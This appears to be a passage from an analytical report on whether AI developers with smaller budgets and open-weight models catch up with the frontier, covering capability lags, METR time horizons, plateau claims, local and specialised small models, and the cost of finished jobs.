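So log log growth is the borderline. A measure that rises with the log log of compute keeps a constant gap forever, and one that rises faster never closes its gap and may widen it. When compute grows a hundred-million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^28 operations, the logarithm of its logarithm rises only from 3.83 to 4.17. It is hard to think of a useful ability that improves more slowly than that and still has no ceiling. In practice, then, the theorem implies that whether the gap closes depends mostly on whether the measure has a ceiling.

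That doesn't settle the question, because an ability can usually be measured in two ways. In chess, we can measure how often a program beats the world champion, which has an upper limit, or how strong it is, which doesn't. A standard definition of strength gives each player a number, and a player's chance of winning is their number divided by the sum of both players' numbers. Leaving draws aside, a program 100 times as strong as the champion wins 99% of their games, and one 10,000 times as strong wins 99.99%. The two programs are practically the same against a human, but the stronger one wins 99% of the games between them. A cheap phone can now beat any grandmaster, so the gap has closed for someone who wants to beat people but not for someone who builds chess programs.

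The time horizon works the same way. Suppose a model gets each step of a job wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps. The longest job it finishes without a mistake half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate would make the horizon ten times longer, even though a rate below 1% has less than one percentage point left to fall.

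Capability indexes show the same split. Each benchmark in Epoch AI's index has a top score. But according to research cited by Fogelson and colleagues, the index itself rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it has no ceiling. On such a scale, the gap between the two developers would grow by the same number of points every year.

### Two software engineers

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use AI agents to write code. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. The second wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with tolerable reliability. The first engineer's measure is bounded, since the agent can't be right more than 100% of the time, while the second's, the length of the job, is unbounded.

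The paper's appendix gives constants that put numbers on this. The frontier's time horizon starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 and doubles every seven months, METR's long-run estimate. A fixed-budget developer, level with the frontier when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed. The gap in success rates then depends heavily on the length of the job (the last row carries the paper's formula on to a working week):

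| Length of the job for a person | Widest gap in success rate | When the gap is widest | Gap in March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 34 points | autumn 2026 | 3 points |
| 4 hours | 47 points | end of 2027 | 8 points |
| 40 hours | 66 points | early 2030 | 38 points |

By 2033, an engineer who checks the work every hour would barely notice which model was doing it. An engineer who delegates would be choosing between a model with a horizon of 67 hours and one with a horizon of about 14,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work. The same technology trend produces both results, so whether the gap matters depends on how the engineer uses the model. The researchers call their curves stylised and not forecasts.

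The distinction also matters for chip export controls. On a bounded measure, a country cut off from the best chips eventually catches up if its effective compute keeps growing, so the controls only delay it. On an unbounded measure, the controls can keep it behind indefinitely.

### The lag grows while the score gap shrinks

The lag in months behaves differently from either kind of score. At year t the fixed-budget developer has 4^t times its original effective compute. The frontier had that much at the earlier time u for which 12^u = 4^t, so

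u = t × ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56t

and the lag is t − u, or 0.44t. It grows by 0.44 years, a bit over five months, with every year that passes. The wait in the other direction is longer. To reach the level that the frontier has today, the fixed-budget developer needs until year 1.79t, so the wait grows by 0.79 years per year.

The choice of test doesn't enter into this calculation. As long as a model's ability depends only on effective compute, the lag is the same on a bounded measure as on an unbounded one. Here is the worked case again, with the time horizon taken as the inverse of the loss above the floor:

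| Year | Loss gap | Frontier horizon as a multiple of the fixed-budget one | Lag | Wait to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 16 months | 29 months |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.3 | 27 months | 48 months |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.4 | 53 months | 95 months |
| 20 | 0.01 | 29 | 106 months | 190 months |

From year 5 to year 10 the loss gap halves and the lag doubles, so the fixed-budget developer is catching up when measured by loss but falling behind when measured by lag.

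The horizon column probably understates the gap by a wide margin. If the horizon were the inverse of loss, the frontier's would double every 22 months in this example, but METR's long-run estimate is every seven months. At METR's pace, the frontier's horizon at year 10 would be nearly 200 times the other developer's, not 5.4 times. One likely reason for the difference is that much of the recent progress on long jobs came from training models to reason and act, which a formula based on text prediction doesn't capture.

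### Why the observed lag has hardly grown

On these numbers, a developer that matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and never raised its budget would now be about 20 months behind. The best open-weight models are about three months behind on a broad mix of tests, and were eight to ten months behind on private tests in the spring. They trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The gap on the capability index has also grown more slowly than a fixed budget would predict. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so a developer with a fixed budget would fall about six points further behind each year. Epoch AI measured a gap of seven points in October 2025 and eight the following May.

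The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not fixed-budget developers. If a challenger doubles its spending every year while the frontier triples its own, the lag in the worked case grows by only two months a year. If the challenger also triples its spending, the lag stays constant, and its length depends on how much less compute the challenger has. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the challenger would be about 11 months behind, because the frontier's effective compute takes 11 months to grow tenfold. If distillation narrows the shortfall to 2.5-fold, the lag is 4.4 months. The 2.5-fold figure is a guess, so the closeness to Epoch AI's four-month figure may be luck, but the two lags are at least compatible.

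Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that the challengers' budgets have risen unevenly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, 1.45 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took a year earlier. That is roughly the increase a flat budget would buy as chips get cheaper. Over the same period, the lag on private tests grew from its low point. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Models of that size normally take much more compute to train, and by November the measured lag at release had fallen to about two months. Both changes in the lag fit the theory, but two changes in two years are weak evidence for it.

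In theory, followers also gain because returns diminish, and the catching up that Raman and colleagues found on LM Arena is consistent with that. Developers with weaker previous models improved more. Once the researchers accounted for how good a developer's previous model was, a stronger rival did not predict a better next model.

### Progress that leaders keep to themselves

The worked case assumes everyone makes the same fourfold progress each year. But Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 and almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. If the fixed-budget developer's effective compute only doubles each year because leaders keep the rest of the gains to themselves, while the frontier's still grows 12-fold, the loss gap peaks at 0.44 instead of 0.21 and is still 0.32 at year 10. On a bounded measure, the gap eventually closes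 because the follower keeps improving, but few companies or governments plan that far ahead.

So far, companies' secret methods seem to have mattered less than their spending on compute. Mertens and colleagues traced most of the best models' performance to compute, and they attribute only 14 to 18% of the differences among all the models they studied to the company that built them.

Another difficulty is that some improvements help only developers with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and compared them with LSTMs, the design they replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable 2023 models gives an advantage of about 350-fold.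 For a developer training with 10^16 operations, a decade or so of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from chips over ten years.

If that's right, a developer with $1,000 never got the 2.8-fold yearly gain that the 2025 paper assumed. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Fogelson and colleagues treat scale-dependent gains as extra growth for the frontier, which delays convergence on bounded measures but doesn't prevent it.

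Secret progress could also speed up if leaders use their best models to do their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in staff or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of their own speed-up suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. The paper describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Past the threshold, frontier progress would keep accelerating, and the lag would grow by much more than five months a year unless new methods leaked out as quickly as the labs found them.

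### When only the best model gets paid

Fogelson and colleagues leave rank out of their theorem because rank depends on several developers at once. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer wins it even when the runner-up is only slightly behind on a measure that has nearly reached its ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can capture the profit, and lawsuits, where each side aims to beat the other's argument.

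Most contests involve some luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. If strength grew the way the time horizon does in the worked case, a fixed-budget model would win 38% of its contests against the frontier model in year 3 and 16% in year 10. But over the same years it would win more often against a fixed opponent, such as a human professional. So the 2025 paper's conclusion is the wrong one to rely on for markets in which AI systems compete directly with one another.

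### If frontier spending slows

Frontier developers can't triple their spending forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. Keeping up fourfold yearly growth would then mean more than doubling investment every year, starting from around a trillion dollars.

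Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that around 2027 runs will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense.

Suppose the frontier's spending in the worked case stops growing after year 5. By then the frontier has 243 times the fixed-budget developer's compute, and it keeps that advantage. The loss gap at year 10 is 0.07, instead of the 0.10 it would have been if spending had kept growing. The frontier's horizon stays at 2.3 times the other developer's instead of rising to 5.4 times. The lag still climbs to about four years and stays there, because shared progress of 4x a year takes about four years to make up a factor of 243. So when spending stops growing, an unbounded gap stops widening, at least as a ratio, but doesn't close.

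Whether spending slows depends partly on what customers want. If they mostly pay for abilities with a ceiling, extra scale earns less and less, and investors have less reason to fund it. If they pay for ever longer jobs, a lead is worth defending. That is why Fogelson and colleagues single out the revenue of AI systems as an important measure of capability. (Actual progress at the frontier is a separate question from this arithmetic.)

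### How long the long run is

For the $1,000 developer, the 2025 paper measures from 2017, when that budget could still train a leading model. With the paper's preferred exponent, the gap would have peaked around 2020. But the exponent is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 in their own experiments, and other studies have found values from 0.092 to 0.154. With 0.093 in the worked case, the peak is just as high but comes after almost six years instead of three and a half, and the loss gap is still 0.18 at year 10. An older estimate of 0.057 puts the peak after about a decade.

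The gap also reopens whenever people begin to care about harder tasks. When Thompson and his co-authors modelled work that requires five correct exam answers in a row rather than just one, the frontier kept its advantage for longer. The table for the two engineers shows the same pattern, as the gap is widest in 2026 for one-hour jobs and in 2030 for week-long jobs. A developer with a fixed budget could close the gap on every job that interested buyers in 2026 and find that by then buyers wanted longer jobs done.

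## Is progress at the frontier levelling off?

The calculations so far assume that the frontier keeps advancing. If it stopped, a developer eight months behind would catch up in about eight months, and a country that had concentrated on spreading cheap models would have given up nothing. People have announced several times that progress has stopped, but they have meant different things.

Sometimes a "plateau" means only that scores have neared the top of a test. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam that the best models have nearly mastered. By early 2026, the best score on its successor, Humanity's Last Exam, had risen from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. That is a 5.2-fold increase in the ratio of right to wrong answers. Three more increases of the same size would take the score to 81%, then 96%, then 99%. The last would look like a stall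 on a chart, although the models had improved as much as before by this measure.

Others who say progress is levelling off mean that each gain takes more compute than the last. This has been true for as long as researchers have measured it, and the loss formula in the previous section reflects it. Progress has been steady because developers multiply their compute every year. The growing need for compute is a reason to expect a slowdown when budgets stop growing, but it doesn't show that one has begun.

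A third kind of plateau would matter for followers, one in which new models stop beating old ones even on tests where scores could still rise a lot.

### Two earlier reports of a plateau

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, based on the opinions of unnamed OpenAI employees who had used it. Within days Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had flattened out. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was "no wall".

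OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI scores it at 137.6 on its capability index, 11 points above GPT-4, which came out two years earlier, and about two points above the trend for models that don't reason at length. So pre-training was still improving models at its old pace. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7. The reports were right that bigger pre-training runs had become a poor use of additional money, but AI progress was not ending, because developers had found a better use for that money in reasoning models.

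The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted a second round of doubts about progress at the frontier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model overdue and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. Critics pointed to GPT-5's simple mistakes and to how little it improved on o3, which was less than four months old. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored only three points above o3. It scored 24 points above GPT-4, but users had already received most of that gain through o1 and o3.

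The record score on the index rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both come to just under 15 points a year.

### The pace of the frontier since 2023

Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to two groups of record-setting models. The line for the ten models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that did not reason at length rises 6 points a year, and the line for the thirteen reasoning models from o1-mini onwards rises 14 points a year.

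When the data end, on 1 September 2026, no model had beaten Fable 5 for twelve weeks, which left the record about 2.7 points below the line. The record was 3.6 points below the line in November 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the summer of 2026 was an ordinary gap between records.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models had changed the pace of progress on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked which best predicted the rest. On three of them (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best description was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools, showed no acceleration.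 The three that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It avoids the ceiling problem by linking easy tests to hard ones, using CAISI's formula with one extra number, α:

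score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is capability, D is difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on each benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no data on dates or compute, but frontier capability still rose almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

In those units, the paper scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, while the index scores them at 130 and 150. One unit is therefore about 24 index points, and the paper's pace is about 13 points a year. Fable 5 came out after the paper, so it is a fair test of that pace. From GPT-5 to Fable 5 the record rose by about 0.62 units a year, towards the upper end of the interval.

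As with CAISI's scale, a single number hides uneven abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of fixing software bugs and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did the reverse. A developer that focuses on what the index tests will seem to be improving faster than it is.

### Time horizons beyond the reach of the tests

METR's time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but METR keeps running out of tasks long enough to measure it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 while being timed, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

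Its individual measurements since then are uncertain. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then cut it to about 12 when it corrected an error in its statistics in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the calculation without treating the human task times as exact. A plausible systematic error in those times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

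The growth rate is much more certain, because an error that shifts all the horizons together doesn't change the slope. METR's fit gives a doubling about every 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. ErnestScribbler's variations changed that figure by less than 10%. A separate analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates 4.3 months, but also finds that the data can't show whether growth is exponential or follows some other curve. The data could therefore include a recent slowdown that no one can detect yet.

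METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

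### Progress on real research work

METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a more concrete picture of what a few months of frontier progress are worth. People had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one task, of a kind that models are good at.

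The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such results mislead. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with what Google and OpenAI report about their own researchers' use of AI agents. In that work, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that extend METR's benchmark trend give figures 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

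OpenAI interprets its data more optimistically. Its *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Both descriptions can be right, because agents seem to have become far more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. We can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month by assuming typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The length of task that agents complete half the time then rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. This fit is uncertain because it uses only two points per month, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents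 improve. Still, the October figure of about 16 minutes agrees with Naam's.

### Has the frontier sped up?

Some evidence points to acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

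Several things weaken the finding as evidence about the frontier as a whole. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other versions of the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Part of Anthropic's speed was also catching up. On Epoch AI's index, its best model of November 2025 was three points below the leader, and Fable 5 took the lead the following June.

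The result also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and expects very fast progress, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that speeds up its own development.) dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data well. Among public models, the frontier has kept its pace of about 14 points a year, though it may be moving faster inside at least one company.

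### Mathematics in 2026

This autumn's results in mathematics show that the frontier is still improving. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. On 24 November it released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Half a century of research had lowered the best known value from 3, for the schoolbook method, to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

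Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

How far this applies to other work depends on two features of mathematics. First, a failed attempt does little harm. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That rate is remarkable for open problems but would be unacceptable in accounting. Second, a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. OpenAI did so for fewer than half of the manuscripts, and it withdrew three within a day because of a sign error.

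Models also still do badly at tasks whose results nobody can check mechanically. Mowshowitz, who is not an AI sceptic, describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

### Why progress could still slow

The best argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep increasing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, as fast as they did to improve reasoning models. They began with very little, so they could increase it enormously without spending much more overall. Suppose it took 1% of training compute at first and half after two years, while total compute grew fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would then have grown about 28-fold a year. After that, its share would have little room to rise, so it could grow only about as fast as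 total compute. If each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, progress from this source would fall to about two fifths of its former speed.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted on these grounds that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, by its estimate, towards the threefold annual rate seen before 2024. The data through November don't show this slowdown yet, but the predicted period runs through 2027.

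Running a model for longer has limits too. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that letting a model write more before it answers raises its scores by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in text, and the extra text adds to the cost of every use. Ord also argued from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning costs even more for the same gain. If that is right, the jump from models that answer at once to models that think for an hour was largely a one-off.

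OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. That is about $50,000 per working month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

Further progress therefore depends on continued spending, and for now revenue is growing fast enough to encourage it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the leading companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

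If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. If the MIT group's growth rates are right and the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the pace would fall from 14 points a year to about 7, close to what it was before reasoning models. The true figure would probably be lower, since companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute.

### From pace to lag

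Open-weight models were eight points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index in the first five months of 2026. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals about seven months of progress, but Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months.

Someone who took both of its figures at face value would conclude that the frontier had sped up to 24 points a year. It had not. Between 1 January and 28 May the record rose 6.6 points, a rate of about 16 a year. The mismatch comes from the two features of Epoch AI's counting described earlier, its lenient rule for ties and its treatment of records as steps. The September scores show how much the steps matter:

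| Open-weight model | Score | Points behind the leader | Lag at 14 points a year | Time since a model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.9 months | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 months | 5.0 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 months | 6.9 months |
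| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

The lags in the last column are never longer than those in the column before it, and on average they are a month shorter. Kimi K2.6 scored just above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag counts from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, eleven weeks after the trend line passed K2.6's score.

The steps therefore explain about one of the three missing months, and the rule for ties explains the other two.

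So the four-month lag is compatible with a frontier that gains a steady 14 points a year. At that pace, a model four months behind trails by nearly five points, compared with two when the frontier gained six points a year.

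## For which work is a model behind the frontier good enough?

Five points on a capability index can be worth a great deal to one buyer and nothing to another. If a company wants software to read the date and total off an invoice, a more capable model can't improve on one that already gets both right. That work has a threshold, but in open-ended work, such as a lawsuit or a long software job that an engineer hands to an agent, a better result keeps being worth more.

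How hard a task is is separate from how much better work is worth. Checking a tax return against the rules is hard, but once it has been checked correctly, the job is done. A passable advertisement is easy to write, yet the best one may earn far more than an average one.

Whether a job has a threshold also depends on how people check it. In *I added an open weights model to my coding benchmark*, Latitude, which makes tools for tracing AI agents, gave five frontier models 410 coding tasks. When the models could run their code against tests, all five fixed every bug, so a buyer gained no ability by choosing one over another. Their ability differed on only one bug, which they had to diagnose without tests. Both GPT-5.6 models solved it every time, and the Claude models mostly failed. One bug is little evidence, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that can run tests can see when its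 fix has failed and try again.

### A million queries on local models

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ordinary use local models can handle. It tested more than 20 models on 500,000 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, two sets of exam questions, and 500,000 reasoning questions, mostly about science, mathematics and computing. Each model uses at most 20 billion parameters per token, few enough for a good desktop or laptop to reply at a comfortable speed.

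The headline result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the queries. That figure counts a query as handled if the best local model for that query gets it right, as though the user always knew which of the 20 to ask. The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, managed 71.3%. It has 120 billion parameters in all, so it needs something like a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. The paper's appendix compares individual models:

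| Model | Chat prompts | Reasoning questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA (graduate exam) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 87.4% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2% | 65.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.3% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.9% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 56.2% | 60.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B succeeds on chat prompts as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model of 2025. These prompts seldom have one right answer, so the researchers had a language model compare each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as success. That is a fairly easy standard to meet.

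Local models do worse on questions with a definite answer. In the paper's main text, the best local model for each reasoning question is right 88.3% of the time. In its appendix, 63.0% of these questions are solved by at least one local model, as are about 41% of those in architecture and engineering. The 63.0% figure apparently comes from a smaller group of models. With that figure, local models can handle about 81% of the chat and reasoning queries combined.

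The "watt" in the title refers to the paper's measure of efficiency, accuracy divided by the power a computer draws. By that measure, the best local combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. But running a model at home doesn't in itself save energy. With the same model, an Nvidia data-centre chip gets 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as an Apple M4 Max. It can also answer dozens of people's queries at once, which cuts the energy per query more than tenfold.

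The savings come from using a smaller model wherever one is good enough. The researchers simulated a day with 80 million queries, in which a router sent each query to one of four small models or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59% compared with sending everything to the large model. The researchers assumed that every misrouted query went to the large model, so no quality was lost. A real router would probably let some wrong answers through, since small models often fail to detect their own mistakes, as they did in the terminal study by Suvarna and colleagues.

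These results are for single questions. The researchers also tried 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests an assistant's use of tools over several steps. On a Mac, MiniMax-M2.5 completed 14.2% of them and Qwen3-30B completed 6.4%. The same models did only slightly better on data-centre chips, so the Mac was not the main problem.

### Small models trained for one job

If a job is narrow and comes up often, training can make a tiny model better at it than an untrained frontier model. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, trained five small models on relation extraction, which means reading a passage that mentions two things and naming the relation between them, such as a person and their birthplace. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true relations it finds. These are the averages over seven public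 datasets:

| Model | Trained for the task? | Worked examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 2 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 2 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | None | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | None | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | None | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | None | 0.66 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has half a billion parameters and takes up less than a gigabyte. Without the two worked examples, it loses most of its lead over GPT-5.4, but the 3-billion-parameter model keeps a clear lead.

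Christou and Tsoumakas don't claim that small models are better in general. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the dataset's own label. The small models had trained on as many as 200,000 labelled examples, while the frontier models were given only a list of the permitted labels. GPT-5.4 also ran on its default setting, which doesn't reason before answering. RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, also beat both frontier models after training on the task. The advantage therefore came from the training, and a frontier model with the same training might well have won. But for a company that needs only this one job done, the small model would still be far cheaper to run.

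Adapting a model can be expensive. Thomson Reuters spent roughly $40 million on staff and computing over two years to adapt Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to its own material, according to reports collected in *Small Is Beautiful* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). The final training run accounted for only about $450,000 of that. A company with a few thousand documents to sort would do better to rent a general model.

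Software agents may offer many such narrow jobs. The Nvidia paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* points out that an agent's program usually needs each reply in one fixed format and breaks if the format varies, so it has little use for a model's versatility. The paper proposes recording 10,000 to 100,000 of an agent's calls to a large model, sorting them into types and training a small model for each type. It estimates that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates office workflows) and 70% in Cradle (which operates other programs by looking at the screen).

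Those percentages are the researchers' judgements about what the calls are for. They didn't replace any of the models and measure the results. The researchers work for Nvidia, which sells the gaming cards that small models run on but also earns a great deal from the data centres that run large ones. Some of the small models they cite as evidence are Nvidia's own, although they say the views in the paper are theirs alone. They concede that a server for one specialised model may sit idle much of the time, while a general model shared by many customers stays busy, and they leave open which arrangement will be cheaper.

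### What a finished job costs

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an average cost per task, which is the cost of running a model through the company's whole index divided by the number of tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task, and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94. By then Fable 5 had fallen to $2.75, still about 70 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.04.

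The average includes tasks that the model failed and leaves out the people who check its work. An employer pays for both, so the cost of a finished job is closer to

cost = a + k + (1 − p) × F

Here a is the price of the AI, k is the cost of checking its work, p is the share of jobs it gets right, and F is the cost of fixing a failure.

The table covers an office that handles 1,000 jobs a month and pays its staff $60 an hour. The AI prices come from Artificial Analysis, and the other figures are assumptions. For routine jobs, such as sorting enquiries, checking an answer takes half a minute, fixing a wrong one takes two minutes, and the three models get 97%, 98% and 99% right. For analysis, such as a market report, checking takes ten minutes, a failure takes an hour to fix, and the models get 70%, 80% and 85% right.

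| Monthly cost of 1,000 jobs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $40 | $940 | $2,750 |
| Routine jobs: checking and repairs | $560 | $540 | $520 |
| **Routine jobs: total** | **$600** | **$1,480** | **$3,270** |
| Analysis: checking and repairs | $28,000 | $22,000 | $19,000 |
| **Analysis: total** | **$28,040** | **$22,940** | **$21,750** |

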